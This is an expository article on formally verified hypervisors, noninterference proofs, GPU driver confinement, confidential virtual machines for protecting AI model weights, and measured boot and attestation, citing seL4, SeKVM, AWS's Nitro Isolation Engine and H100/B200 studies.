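Code that matches its specification exactly can still leak secrets if the specification allows it. Noninterference is a way of stating that secrets don't leak. It requires that if two states look the same to an observer, they still look the same after any permitted step.

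Write *s ≈ₐ t* if machine A cannot tell states *s* and *t* apart. In the toy system, this means that the ownership table is the same in both states and that every page A owns has the same contents. B's pages may differ. Let *step(s, o)* be the state after operation *o*. Noninterference requires, for every pair of states and every permitted operation:

if *s ≈ₐ t*, then *step(s, o) ≈ₐ step(t, o)*

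Suppose A owns page 1, B owns page 2, and two states differ only in B's data. The hypervisor then moves page 2 to A.

| | Page 1 (A's) | Page 2 (B's) | What A reads after a move without erasing | What A reads after a move with erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State *s* | 5 | 7 | 5 and 7 | 5 and 0 |
| State *t* | 5 | 9 | 5 and 9 | 5 and 0 |

Before page 2 moves from B to A, A can read only page 1, which contains 5 in both states. If the hypervisor doesn't erase page 2, A can tell the states apart after the move and so learns B's data. Erasing the page preserves the property. Letting B write to its own page also preserves it, because the write changes nothing A can read.

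The formula covers one step, but a server performs billions. If the two states still look alike after each step, they look alike after any sequence of steps. Proofs of more complicated policies use similar arguments, called unwinding lemmas, to extend a result about single steps to whole runs. According to *Formalization of security* (2026), the computer scientist John Rushby used an early proof tool to check such lemmas for systems in which information may flow only through specific channels.

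The definition of "looks alike" needs as much scrutiny as the proof. The toy definition lets A see the whole ownership table, so A can learn how much memory B has, but this isn't a leak under the theorem. If the table were hidden, even the erasing version would fail, because the move works when B owns page 2 but not when nobody does, so A can tell those two states apart. Real proofs usually permit some flows of this kind, called declassification.

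Refinement can also undermine secrecy if the specification leaves a choice open. Suppose a request for memory may return any free page. The code could return page 4 when a secret bit of B's is 0 and page 5 when it is 1. The specification allows both answers, but the choice of page reveals the bit. The specification therefore has to settle such choices fully, or the proof has to show that they don't depend on secrets.

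### Separation kernels, seL4 and SeKVM

In 1981 Rushby proposed the separation kernel, a minimal component that only keeps the parts of a system apart. Other software sets how much memory each part gets and when it runs. His paper set out a design and a way to reason about it, and later projects verified working code.

The best-known of these is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, does only what an abstract specification allows. They wrote about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of C, in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant program that helps people build proofs and checks every step.

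The refinement proof showed only that seL4 did what its specification said. *Formalization of security* recounts later proofs in the same system that seL4 also enforces integrity, limits how programs can acquire authority, and satisfies a form of noninterference. The main proofs covered a kernel running on one processor core. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts, but still test the unverified parts and the assumptions they can't formalise.

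Cloud servers have many processor cores, and their operators mostly use large hypervisors that were not designed to be formally verified. In 2021, a team at Columbia University presented SeKVM, a modified version of KVM that addressed both difficulties. The team moved the code that protects guests' memory and registers into a component of about 3,800 lines. The rest of KVM and the surrounding Linux kernel lost direct access to guests' data and had to call this component for any operation that affected it.

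The team then proved that guests' data stays secret and unaltered even if an attacker controls the whole unproved part. A flaw like PwnEscape, which is in the kernel's networking code, would be in that part. But the proof assumes that guests encrypt the data they send through the host's devices. This is practical for a disk but not for a GPU, which needs a model's weights unencrypted.

A verified hypervisor can still have security bugs, either in anything the model leaves out or because the specification is too weak to rule them out. Columbia Engineering's announcement of SeKVM therefore went too far in saying that verification means "there are no hidden security bugs to worry about".

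### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS put the same kind of split into commercial use with its Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program beneath the Nitro Hypervisor. The program controls the processor's translation tables and separates guests from one another and from the hypervisor (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*).

The Nitro Hypervisor used to enforce isolation between virtual machines while also handling device drivers and AWS's own features, which made it hard to prove correct. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the hypervisor still creates guests, allocates resources and schedules work, but no longer has its former privileges. It must now send the isolation engine a request, or hypercall, for any operation that touches a guest's state, and the engine checks the request before acting.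 An attacker who took over the hypervisor through a faulty driver would still have to get past the engine to reach a guest's state.

AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of the Rust programming language that it calls μRust. It left out some advanced features, such as choosing at run time which version of a function to call, because they make code harder to reason about. AWS then defined the meaning of each μRust construct in Isabelle/HOL, which gave it a model of the implementation to reason about.

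The specification gives each function a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition holds, the function must finish and leave the system in a state that satisfies the postcondition. One contract covers the case where a guest's virtual processor asks the engine to switch on that same processor. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine returns the error "AlreadyOn" and changes nothing else.

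To prove a contract, AWS works out the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true beforehand for the code to work correctly. If *x + y* is stored in an 8-bit number, the weakest precondition is that the sum is at most 255. AWS then has to show that the contract's own precondition guarantees this. Code that could overflow, like the NVIDIA kernel module in the January 2026 bulletin, would fail this step unless the contract ruled out the values that cause the overflow.

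Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in an abstract for the 2026 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP), group the results into three classes:

- Functional correctness: the engine behaves as its specification says. Because of how AWS states the contracts, this also establishes that operations finish, access memory safely and don't fail with runtime errors.
- Confidentiality: a guest's state stays hidden from an observer, "up to permitted declassification flows". This is a form of noninterference.
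- Integrity: operations on one guest do not affect the private state of another.

The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 in June 2026. The launch announcements don't give a line count for the engine's own code, so we can't use them to compare its proof-to-code ratio with seL4's. Mulligan adds that AWS used two other proof tools, Iris and Verus, for the locks that stop several processor cores from changing the same data at once. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also lists the engine among the uses of Verus.

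In June 2026, Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine was available on all instances (AWS's name for rented virtual machines) that use Graviton5, AWS's own Arm processor. The engine is always on, so customers don't have to choose it.

### Which operations the proof covers

InfoQ (2026) reported at the launch that the engine "provides mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines". In the more exact ITP abstract, Chong and colleagues write that the proof covers the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines, guests' power management, various utility hypercalls and a subset of abort handling, which deals with failed memory accesses and similar events. They say that proofs are still to come for the management of PCI devices, a class that includes most GPUs and network cards, and for the virtual interrupt controller, which signals to a guest that a device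 needs attention.

Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". The ITP abstract repeats those words but then gives a narrower list, which is the better guide for operators.

The gap affects the proved operations too, because their contracts hold only if the state beforehand satisfies their preconditions. Suppose the toy hypervisor has nine proved operations and one unproved operation. If the unproved one accidentally gives the same page to both A and B, every later operation starts from a state that the proof rules out. The nine proofs remain valid but no longer apply to that server. Saidi's wording allows for this by limiting the guarantee to "any sequence of events covered by the verification".

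Unproved operations, including the interrupt controller's code, may still be correct, and AWS also reviews and tests the engine. But interrupt controllers are complicated enough to deserve attention. ITScape, the 2026 escape from KVM on Arm, exploited the code that emulates one.

### What the proof assumes

AWS published a white paper on the engine's scope and assumptions. According to Saidi, two of those assumptions are that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

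The compiler matters because AWS's proof is about μRust code, as its engineers defined the language, while the processor runs machine code. If the compiler departed from that definition when translating an expression, the theorem would describe a slightly different program from the one on the server. The engineers reduced this risk by generating runnable code from the specifications and using it in tests. For seL4 on some Arm processors, Thomas Sewell and colleagues went further in 2013 by proving that the compiled binary matched the C code, so seL4's users no longer had to trust the compiler in the same way.

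The hardware assumption is that the chip's protection features work as specified. AWS's proof relies on a mathematical description of the Graviton5 architecture, so its conclusions apply only if the chip behaves as described. Processor makers sometimes ship chips with flaws in these features. AMD's chips, for example, accepted forged microcode, and no proof of the software running on them would have revealed the flaw.

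Side channels are another limit. A guest may learn something from how long an operation takes, even if it can't read another guest's data. In the toy system, B's activity could push A's data out of the processor cache, a small, fast memory they share, and so slow A's next read. The definition of *s ≈ₐ t* covers ownership and contents but not time, so this leak doesn't violate noninterference. *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, 2024) states that ordinary isolation is too weak against such attacks and that stronger guarantees need hardware support.

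AWS's published list of proved properties doesn't mention timing. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how AWS keeps customers from sharing a processor core and its nearest caches at the same time. This defence removes some of the channels most useful to attackers, but it is a rule for allocating hardware and is not part of the theorem.

The theorem doesn't guarantee availability either. The Nitro Hypervisor still controls when guests run, so a failure in it could stop a guest without violating confidentiality or integrity.

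### What outsiders can check

AWS wrote the engine, its specification and its proof, but readers don't have to trust the company's logic. Only a small part of Isabelle's code can create theorems, so a mistaken step elsewhere cannot produce a false one. A reviewer can therefore skip most of the 330,000 lines and focus on the theorem's wording, the definitions it uses and the assumptions. According to Amazon Science, an ordinary laptop could check the proof in half an hour when the proof had about 250,000 lines.

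This requires access to the files. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that AWS would let customers review the implementation and proofs. In June, Saidi said AWS planned to let third parties inspect them, but gave no date.

The general proof library, AutoCorrode, has been open source since 2025. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) describes a tutorial AWS offered at a programming-languages conference that year, with exercises based on the engine. The library and tutorial let specialists learn the method and judge whether it is sound. To confirm the result, they would need the engine's source and complete proofs. NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro doesn't cover the engine, which came later.

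Even with the files, somebody has to judge whether the specification is strong enough. If it doesn't require pages to be erased, a team that hasn't also proved noninterference could produce a valid proof of the leaky *move*. Proving noninterference as well is a useful safeguard, because the attempt may expose a mistake in the detailed contracts.

### Machines with accelerators

The first instance types with the engine, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose machines. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* lists six more Graviton5 types, announced in December 2026, for memory-heavy work, local storage, chip design and networking. It doesn't describe any of them as having an accelerator. It also covers AWS's new Trainium systems for AI but doesn't name their host processor. This evidence doesn't show that the engine protects GPU or Trainium instances, so a customer renting one should ask AWS.

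AWS makes other security claims about accelerator instances. Two years before the engine's release, AWSInsider (2024) quoted the company as saying that its protection against access by AWS staff applies to instances with GPUs, Inferentia and Trainium. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) says that confidentiality holds across AI accelerators "by design". Both claims are about how AWS designed its machines. A review like NCC Group's can support them, but they don't extend the theorem to accelerators.

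Wilson's slides also mention Firecracker under the heading "Same Rigor, Broader Impact", but the text beneath says that AWS applied "the same security-first approach" to it, which is a much weaker claim than a proof. Firecracker is the basis of Nitro Sandboxes, a service from November 2026 that puts each container workload in its own small virtual machine. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) notes that it doesn't support GPU pass-through.

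If AWS did put the engine on an accelerator instance, the lack of a proof for PCI devices would matter immediately. In the toy system, suppose A has a GPU that can read and write memory directly, and an IOMMU table lists the pages the GPU may use. The hypervisor now needs a second invariant, that every page in the GPU's table belongs to A. If the hypervisor moves a page from A to B and correctly updates both guests' translation tables but not the GPU's table, the first invariant and every theorem about what the processor can read still hold, but A can use its GPU to copy B's page.

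Proving the IOMMU code would close that gap. Another open-source hypervisor, NOVA, which is still experimental, added IOMMU protection on AMD processors in 2026 and can restrict each device's memory access page by page. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that NOVA's developers keep specifications and proofs in a separate part of the project. An operator would need to check there whether the proofs cover the new AMD code.

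The GPU's own memory is harder to cover in the proof. When one customer leaves and another arrives, something has to erase the old weights from the card, just as *move* has to erase a page. If the hypervisor relies on the card's firmware to do it, the proof has to assume that this firmware, which is closed code, is correct. The theorem can then establish that the GPU reaches only the right part of main memory, but not that the old weights are erased.

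### Why there is no comparable proof of a GPU driver

Researchers have proved small drivers correct. In 2021, Andres Erbsen and colleagues verified a device that switches a light on and off in response to network packets. Their proof covered the program, its drivers, the compiler and the processor. A later project verified an Ethernet card driver written in Pancake, a language designed for writing verifiable drivers. No comparable proof is known for a complete GPU driver, and the most obvious reason is that GPU drivers are much larger.

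NVIDIA's open kernel modules contain about 1.4 million lines of code, roughly 160 times as many as seL4 had in 2009. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, verifying them would take about 32 million lines of proof. Klein and colleagues reported that the seL4 proof took about 11 person-years, excluding tool development, so at the same rate the GPU modules would take nearly 1,800 person-years. These estimates are rough. A proof for a single GPU model could leave out much of the code, and tools have improved since 2009, but a driver that wasn't written to be verified would probably take more work per line.

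Describing the hardware is another problem, and money alone would not solve it. To prove that a driver uses a GPU correctly, the team needs an exact account of what every command does, including invalid ones. The GPU's maker may have this internally, but outsiders have only part of it, and an error in their description could make the proof meaningless.

A proof of NVIDIA's kernel modules would have to make assumptions about the firmware that runs on the GSP, a processor on the graphics card. For example, it might assume that when the driver asks the GSP to release memory, no other program can still reach that memory. NVIDIA could try to prove that the firmware behaves this way, but a customer would have no way to check.

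Changing a proved program usually means repairing the proof, so new releases can make a proof out of date. If a team needed a year to finish a proof, operators would already have replaced the version it covered, possibly for security reasons. AWS reduces this problem by keeping the engine small and maintaining the proofs along with the code, which a vendor can do more easily than an outside group.

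A narrower proof is more realistic. Only some of a GPU driver's code controls which program can reach which part of the GPU's memory. If a vendor separated that code from the rest, as the Columbia team did with KVM, it could try to prove that no program can reach another's memory, without verifying the code for video output and power management.

### Memory safety and proved correctness

Vendors more often make the weaker claim that they have checked a driver for certain mistakes or written it in a memory-safe language. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, an early automatic checker, examines a Windows driver's source code for violations of the rules for calling the kernel, such as acquiring the same lock twice. A later version of its analysis engine produced under 4% false alarms, according to a paper cited in *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). A driver can follow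 all these rules and still send the wrong command to its device.

NVIDIA uses SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with proof tools, for some security-critical firmware. A 2022 case study from AdaCore, which sells the tools, mentions code for checking firmware images. AdaCore defines five levels of SPARK use. At the third, the tools have proved that the program has no runtime errors, such as numeric overflow. Only the fifth requires a full proof that the program meets its specification. Firmware described as "written in SPARK" could be at any of these levels, so a buyer needs to ask which level NVIDIA reached and for which firmware. The case study is no evidence that NVIDIA has proved the GSP firmware as a whole.

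In 2025 Linux developers started adding Nova, a Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs that have a GPU System Processor (GSP). Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause use-after-free faults, a large benefit because so many hypervisor and driver flaws are of that type. But Nova still depends on NVIDIA's closed firmware, and drivers, like VMMs, need some "unsafe" code, which the compiler can't fully check. In December 2025 the Linux kernel's CVE team published its first entry for Rust code, CVE-2025-68260, for a race condition around an unsafe operation in Android's Binder driver that could corrupt memory and crash the machine.

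A memory-safe program can also leak data. For example, the version of *move* that doesn't erase the page changes one valid entry in the ownership table and never touches memory it shouldn't. Rust's compiler would accept it, but it gives A access to B's data. Ruling this out requires stating what A is allowed to learn and proving that the code reveals nothing more.

AI models may reduce the work needed to write such proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a simple teaching kernel. If this works on larger programs, it could help with verifying GPU drivers, which are large and frequently updated. Readers wouldn't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a proof assistant would check each step. They would still have to read the specification carefully, especially if an AI model wrote that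 too, and the proof wouldn't show how an undocumented GPU behaves or what its closed firmware does.

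## Limiting what an unverified component can do

Nobody has proved a complete GPU driver correct, and testing misses some flaws, so operators also rely on confinement. They accept a component because even its worst failure would not break the property they want to protect.

Suppose an operator distrusts a network card's firmware and wants to keep the model weights in main memory secret. The operator assumes the card will try to read every page it can reach. If the IOMMU limits the card to a few network buffers, and the software encrypts everything it puts there, the weights stay secret. This protection doesn't require knowing anything about the firmware, but it does depend on the IOMMU, the kernel code that sets it up and the encryption. It also doesn't guarantee availability, because the card can still drop every packet.

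An audit or proof of a component applies to one release. An argument that the component is confined can still hold after the component is updated, because it does not depend on how the component behaves. A change to the barrier that confines the component can invalidate the argument, so an operator that relies on confinement has to focus its review on the barrier.

### Pass-through and the IOMMU

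Pass-through moves the vendor's driver, along with its faults, from the host's kernel to the guest's. The operator then relies more heavily on the IOMMU, because a hostile guest can program the GPU to read or write any address.

How well the IOMMU isolates devices depends partly on the server's wiring. Two devices behind the same PCIe switch may be able to exchange data without going through the IOMMU. Linux puts such devices in one group, which the operator is supposed to assign as a unit. An operator that overrides the grouping to give two GPUs to different tenants may let each GPU reach the other.

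A PCIe feature called Address Translation Services creates a different gap. It lets a device store address translations and mark its requests as already translated, and the IOMMU normally accepts those requests without checking the address again. Hostile firmware could mark a request for any address as already translated. Linux disables the feature for devices it classes as untrusted, but that label is meant for devices on external ports, and a GPU inside a server doesn't normally get it. The operator can turn the feature off for the whole machine, with some loss of speed.

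### Filtering calls to a shared driver

Containers share the host's GPU driver, so the operator can't move it into a guest. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, instead puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary process and is written in Go, a memory-safe language. Its GPU component, nvproxy, works as follows:

1. A program in the container sends a command to what looks like the GPU's device file.
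2. gVisor intercepts the command and looks it up in a list for the installed driver version.
3. If the command is not on the list, gVisor refuses it.
4. Otherwise, gVisor copies the parameters, replaces any addresses and file references with ones that are valid on the host, and calls the driver itself.

A container that only needs to compute then cannot reach flaws in the commands for video output, but it can still reach flaws in memory allocation, because every CUDA program allocates memory. gVisor's documentation therefore tells users to keep updating the NVIDIA driver.

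The filter also misses much of what a program does with the GPU. After the initial setup, CUDA programs submit work without calling the kernel, by writing it into queues that the GPU reads directly. The GPU and its firmware have to prevent one container's work from accessing another's memory.

Command formats change between driver releases, so each release needs its own list. An operator may have to wait for a new version of gVisor before it can install a driver's security fix.

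### Small virtual machine monitors and jailers

QEMU can emulate a wide range of devices, including many that cloud guests never use. Firecracker emulates only a handful, such as a network card, a disk and a serial port, so a hostile guest has much less code to attack.

Firecracker's jailer is meant to limit the damage if a guest takes over the VMM. It starts Firecracker as an unprivileged user with its own small directory tree, and Firecracker then applies a filter that blocks most system calls. An attacker who controls the process needs a second flaw, usually in the host's kernel, to get further. The operator therefore relies on that kernel, where PwnEscape's flaw was.

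AWS's Firecracker-based sandboxes lack GPU pass-through, so they are better suited to running code an AI agent has written than to running the model. Cloud Hypervisor, another small VMM, supports pass-through.

### One tenant per machine

If a host runs only one tenant's guests, a guest that escapes the hypervisor does not expose another tenant's memory. This makes every hypervisor flaw less serious, even if nobody has found or fixed it. To keep tenants apart, the operator relies instead on its scheduling software and on the network, storage and management systems that the host shares with the rest of the data centre.

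Under this arrangement, a tenant that needs one GPU may have to pay for a server with eight. A tenant that takes over the host may also leave it compromised for the next customer.

### Cleaning devices between tenants

In 2019 the security firm Eclypsium tested whether a customer's changes to a rented server's firmware would remain after the customer returned the server. It rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, changed one bit in the management controller's firmware and added an administrator account to the controller. It returned the server and rented it again. IBM had removed the account, but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by rewriting the controllers' firmware between customers.

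A reset stops running code but doesn't change firmware stored in flash memory. On an NVIDIA GPU, a reset removes the GSP firmware, because the driver loads a new copy each time it starts. The card's boot firmware, the VBIOS, stays in flash. A thorough cleaning has five steps:

1. Remove the GPU from the old tenant's guest.
2. Reset the card or cut its power.
3. Erase its memory, including the small memories inside the chip.
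4. Compare the flash with an approved image, or rewrite it.
5. Restart the card and check its firmware version before assigning it to anyone else.

In 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits reported that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear a small, fast on-chip memory between programs. On one AMD card, a second program could collect about 181 MB of leftover data for each query to a 7-billion-parameter language model, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. NVIDIA's GPUs did not have this flaw.

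Rewriting the flash can fail if the update tool relies on the firmware already on the device, because hostile firmware could discard the new image and report success. A separate chip can provide an independent check. According to Gu and colleagues, some NVIDIA boards carry an external controller that authenticates the firmware of the GPU's first security processor, and the processor's own boot code checks that firmware again. Without a minimum version number, these checks would still accept an old signed release with known faults.

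### How a confidential virtual machine excludes the hypervisor

Unlike the mechanisms above, which protect a host or its other tenants, a confidential virtual machine protects a guest from the host. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host's software never receives, and decrypts data only when the guest uses it. This removes the hypervisor from the trusted base for secrecy.

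Devices can't read the guest's private memory either. The guest can encrypt files before storing them on a disk, but a GPU needs readable data, so the guest has to send it secrets through memory that the host can read. On the H100, this works as follows:

1. When the guest's GPU driver starts, it agrees on a shared secret with the GSP. The two derive 44 keys from it, for different channels, directions and levels of privilege.
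2. To send data, software in the guest encrypts it in private memory and copies the result to a staging buffer, which the host can also read.
3. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe.
4. An engine on the GPU checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and puts it in a protected region of GPU memory.

Results return by the same steps in reverse. A counter that changes with each message prevents the host from successfully replaying an old one. The GPU also blocks the host from accessing the protected region. Once a compute engine has used that region, the GPU stops that engine from accessing unprotected memory.

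The guest's driver remains in the trusted base because it holds the secret from which all the keys are derived and passes some of those keys to CUDA. A faulty driver could put unencrypted data in the staging buffer. The GPU's firmware also remains in the trusted base because it manages the other end of the exchange and helps enforce the protected region. A model owner who uses a confidential virtual machine therefore has no reason to examine the GPU driver less carefully.

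### What Gu and colleagues tested on the H100

Gu and colleagues passed one GPU through to a confidential virtual machine on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s. They instrumented NVIDIA's open drivers, replaced an encryption library with a version that recorded calls, and read the staging buffers from the host, as an attacker would.

The team first tested the GPU's control registers by reading about 4.2 million positions in its main register window from the host. With protection off, 7.94% returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned something else. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether those positions matter. The team called on NVIDIA to explain them.

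They then examined the six data paths between the guest and the GPU, with these results for the first five.

| Data path | What was protected | What a hostile host could still learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions and message details. Changing the positions could repeat, skip or reorder commands |
| Memory copies through the GSP | The data | Copies of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal their size |
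| Reports of memory faults | The reports | When a new fault occurs, which the team considered low-risk |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU | The working channels' commands and completion signals | Queue pointers and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | Integrity of the erase commands, through signatures | The commands themselves. The host could also alter the signal that reports completion |

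The GSP commands were easy to locate. The driver keeps a table of their addresses in unencrypted memory, and the first entry is the table's own address. A hostile host can scan memory one page at a time until it finds a page that begins with its own address.

The team didn't report recovering any weights or user data through these weaknesses. Changing a queue pointer might achieve little, because the GPU rejects commands without a valid signature. The altered completion signal is more worrying, because a driver might treat memory as erased before it has been, although the team didn't demonstrate an attack that used it. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining queue information and hiding the timing differences.

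The sixth path, which CUDA uses, carries the weights and user data. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA request encryption keys but could not confirm how it used them. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) later copied 8.25 GiB from a newer GPU to its guest and recorded 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption library. This is some indirect evidence that the driver encrypts all the bulk data, at least in that direction, but it doesn't show that CUDA handles the keys safely.

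### Protection in the accelerator or a bridge to it

NVIDIA built its protection into the GPU. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models without exposing weights or user data, compares this approach with a bridge from an enclave, a protected environment on the CPU.

With a bridge, the accelerator needs no protected mode because the processor or hypervisor ensures that only the enclave can access the accelerator. An operator can therefore use older chips, but data travels to them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight" and say that it needs further protection, such as isolation inside the accelerator and a way to disable debugging functions. If the hypervisor enforces the bridge, it again becomes part of the trusted base for secrecy.

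Built-in protection is stronger against someone who taps the connection, but only the chip's maker can add it. Wang and colleagues surveyed 51 accelerator designs, of which 31 put the main controls in the accelerator or hardware attached to it, 16 put them in privileged software on the host, and four combined the two. They recommend the host-based approach to cloud providers that buy commercial accelerators, partly because providers can fix it with software updates.

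Combined designs such as Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO let a confidential virtual machine accept a device into its protected area after checking it, and hardware encrypts the connection. This removes the need for staging buffers, which expose queue information. However, the device can then access the guest's private memory directly, so its firmware becomes more important.

### Ascend-CC

NVIDIA's design still relies on a protected guest on the host's processor, which holds the weights unencrypted before they go to the GPU. In 2024 Aritra Dhar and colleagues proposed Ascend-CC, a design that does not require trusting the host's processor. It is for Huawei's Ascend chips, which are AI accelerators called neural processing units (NPUs).

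After checking that the NPU is genuine, the model owner and the user each agree on keys directly with it. They encrypt the model's weights, its compiled operations and the inputs. The host stores and forwards this data but cannot read it. Before the NPU decrypts anything, it takes control of the memory involved and blocks the host's access to it. It encrypts the results before giving the memory back.

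Encryption alone would not stop the host from running genuine operations in the wrong order. In discussing GuardAIn, a closely related design for the same chips, Wang and colleagues explain that a host could insert or reorder steps to corrupt a model's answer or leak its parameters. The participants therefore also protect the order of operations, and the NPU checks it.

Faults in the host's kernel or its NPU driver then don't expose the weights. However, secrecy depends even more on one vendor's chip and firmware. Any step that needs readable data also has to happen on the NPU or the user's own machine, which is awkward for a service that searches a company's documents before answering a question.

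Dhar and colleagues reported low overhead with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on a prototype they designed themselves. Their results don't address flaws in the NPU's firmware.

### The cost on Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of NVIDIA's protection on a server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload in an ordinary virtual machine and in a confidential one, using the same disks, model files and GPUs. They turned on the GPUs' protected mode only for the confidential virtual machine.

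| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| Same | 8 | 2.8% and 3.6% less in two repeated tests |
| Same model, 256-token answers | 8 | 14.4% less |
| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 1 | 34–39% less |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | 1 | Median of 1.2% less across ten input and output lengths, 6.5% at worst |
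| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| Same, in 8-bit format | 8 | 24% more time per step |

Most of the single-GPU cost comes from giving the GPU instructions. Each time the processor submits a routine, protection adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, producing the next token for a batch of requests took about 185 submissions, so the expected delay was

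185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

The measured time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 ms. Software can avoid most of this increase by recording a sequence of routines and submitting it all at once. In a synthetic test with 181 routines, protection made separate submissions 2.41 times slower but a recorded sequence only 1.04 times slower.

The standard software lost more because protection forced it to wait for each token to return from the GPU before preparing the next step. The modified version moves that wait to a separate thread. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that software can't remove. Protection therefore slows training, in which GPUs exchange data constantly, more than it slows most serving.

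An operator that needs the output of 1,000 unprotected GPUs would have to buy about 31 more if protection reduced output by 3%, and about 640 more if it reduced output by 39%. Many operators would refuse to buy 640 more, so an operator considering protection should test its own serving software before relying on the 3% figure.

Employees of Confidential.ai wrote the paper. The company presumably benefits if customers think protection adds little overhead, but the paper also reports the cases where overhead was high. They did not test whether the protection is secure, and they left out start-up time and jobs that span several servers. Multi-server jobs could have considerably more overhead, because protected mode on this system blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card.

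Encrypting the accelerator's own memory might also add overhead. Wang and colleagues simulated an NPU whose memory encryption used different block sizes from the processor's, and found that exchanging data between the two devices increased inference time by 40–45%. A simulated NPU is a poor guide to the speed of a B200, but the result shows how much a mismatch between the two encryption systems could slow inference.

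### Whether an excluded hypervisor still needs review

A confidential virtual machine is designed to keep its data secret from the hypervisor. Concluding that the hypervisor is therefore outside the trusted base and needs no review requires several further assumptions to be true.

A hospital using a protected model to read scans needs availability as well as secrecy, and it must still trust the hypervisor to keep the service running. Gu and colleagues put availability outside the scope of both the processor's and the GPU's protection. An operator can reduce the risk by running copies on other hosts, but a faulty update installed on all of them could stop every copy.

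The argument also assumes that secrets don't leak to the hypervisor while the guest runs. The hypervisor can detect when the guest is busy and sometimes measure how its computation affects shared hardware. In 2025 Gast and colleagues used a processor's performance counters to recover a private encryption key from a guest protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA disables fine-grained timers and profiling on protected GPUs to limit such leaks, but Gu and colleagues found that timing could still reveal the size of some transfers.

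A hypervisor can also attack a guest by sending it bad inputs. The guest has to accept interrupts, device responses and network packets from a host it doesn't trust, and much of its kernel was written when developers assumed the host was honest. In 2024 Schlüter and colleagues showed that a hypervisor could change values inside a protected guest by sending unexpected interrupts. They used this to bypass the password checks of two common programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give other examples, including faults in how an enclave reads replies from a key server or looks up network names. Fixing these faults is mainly the job of whoever maintains the guest.

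Someone who can open the server may also be able to attack the hardware that keeps the hypervisor out, and reviewing the hypervisor would not prevent this. Researchers have used such physical access to forge attestation reports. The H100 is not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its memory, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Other hardware is more exposed. Wang and colleagues found that 30 of the 51 designs they surveyed were open to physical attacks because they lacked memory encryption.

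Reviewing the hypervisor does little to protect the secrets of a tenant who distrusts the operator, because a hostile operator could show the tenant a clean version and run another. Such a tenant would usually do better to examine the guest's kernel, its GPU driver and the code that handles messages from the host. A sound hypervisor is valuable to a tenant who trusts the operator but fears other customers, because an outsider who breaks into the hypervisor gains the position needed for the timing and input attacks.

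The operator has the strongest reason to keep reviewing the hypervisor. Suppose a host runs two confidential guests and six ordinary ones, and a tenant in one of the confidential guests exploits a hypervisor flaw to take over the host. The other confidential guest's memory may remain secret, but the attacker can read the memory of all six ordinary guests and shut down all eight. Encryption also prevents the operator from inspecting the attacker's guest to find out how the attack worked.

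## Checking which software is actually running

A confidential virtual machine protects a model's weights from the host only if it runs the software that the model owner approved. The owner usually can't inspect the server, and can't rely on a report from the server's own software, because altered software could produce a false one. With attestation, the hardware signs a report of what it loaded, and someone elsewhere checks the report before sending anything secret.

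### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Secure boot and measured boot both examine each piece of start-up software before it runs. Secure boot blocks code that lacks a valid signature, while measured boot records the code's hash and runs it regardless.

If an intruder replaces a server's kernel with an older release that has a known flaw, secure boot will normally accept it, because the distribution signed that release too. Measured boot won't stop it either, but its record will contain a different hash. Attestation makes this record available to outsiders. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the parties. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party uses the result to make decisions, such as whether to hand over a key.

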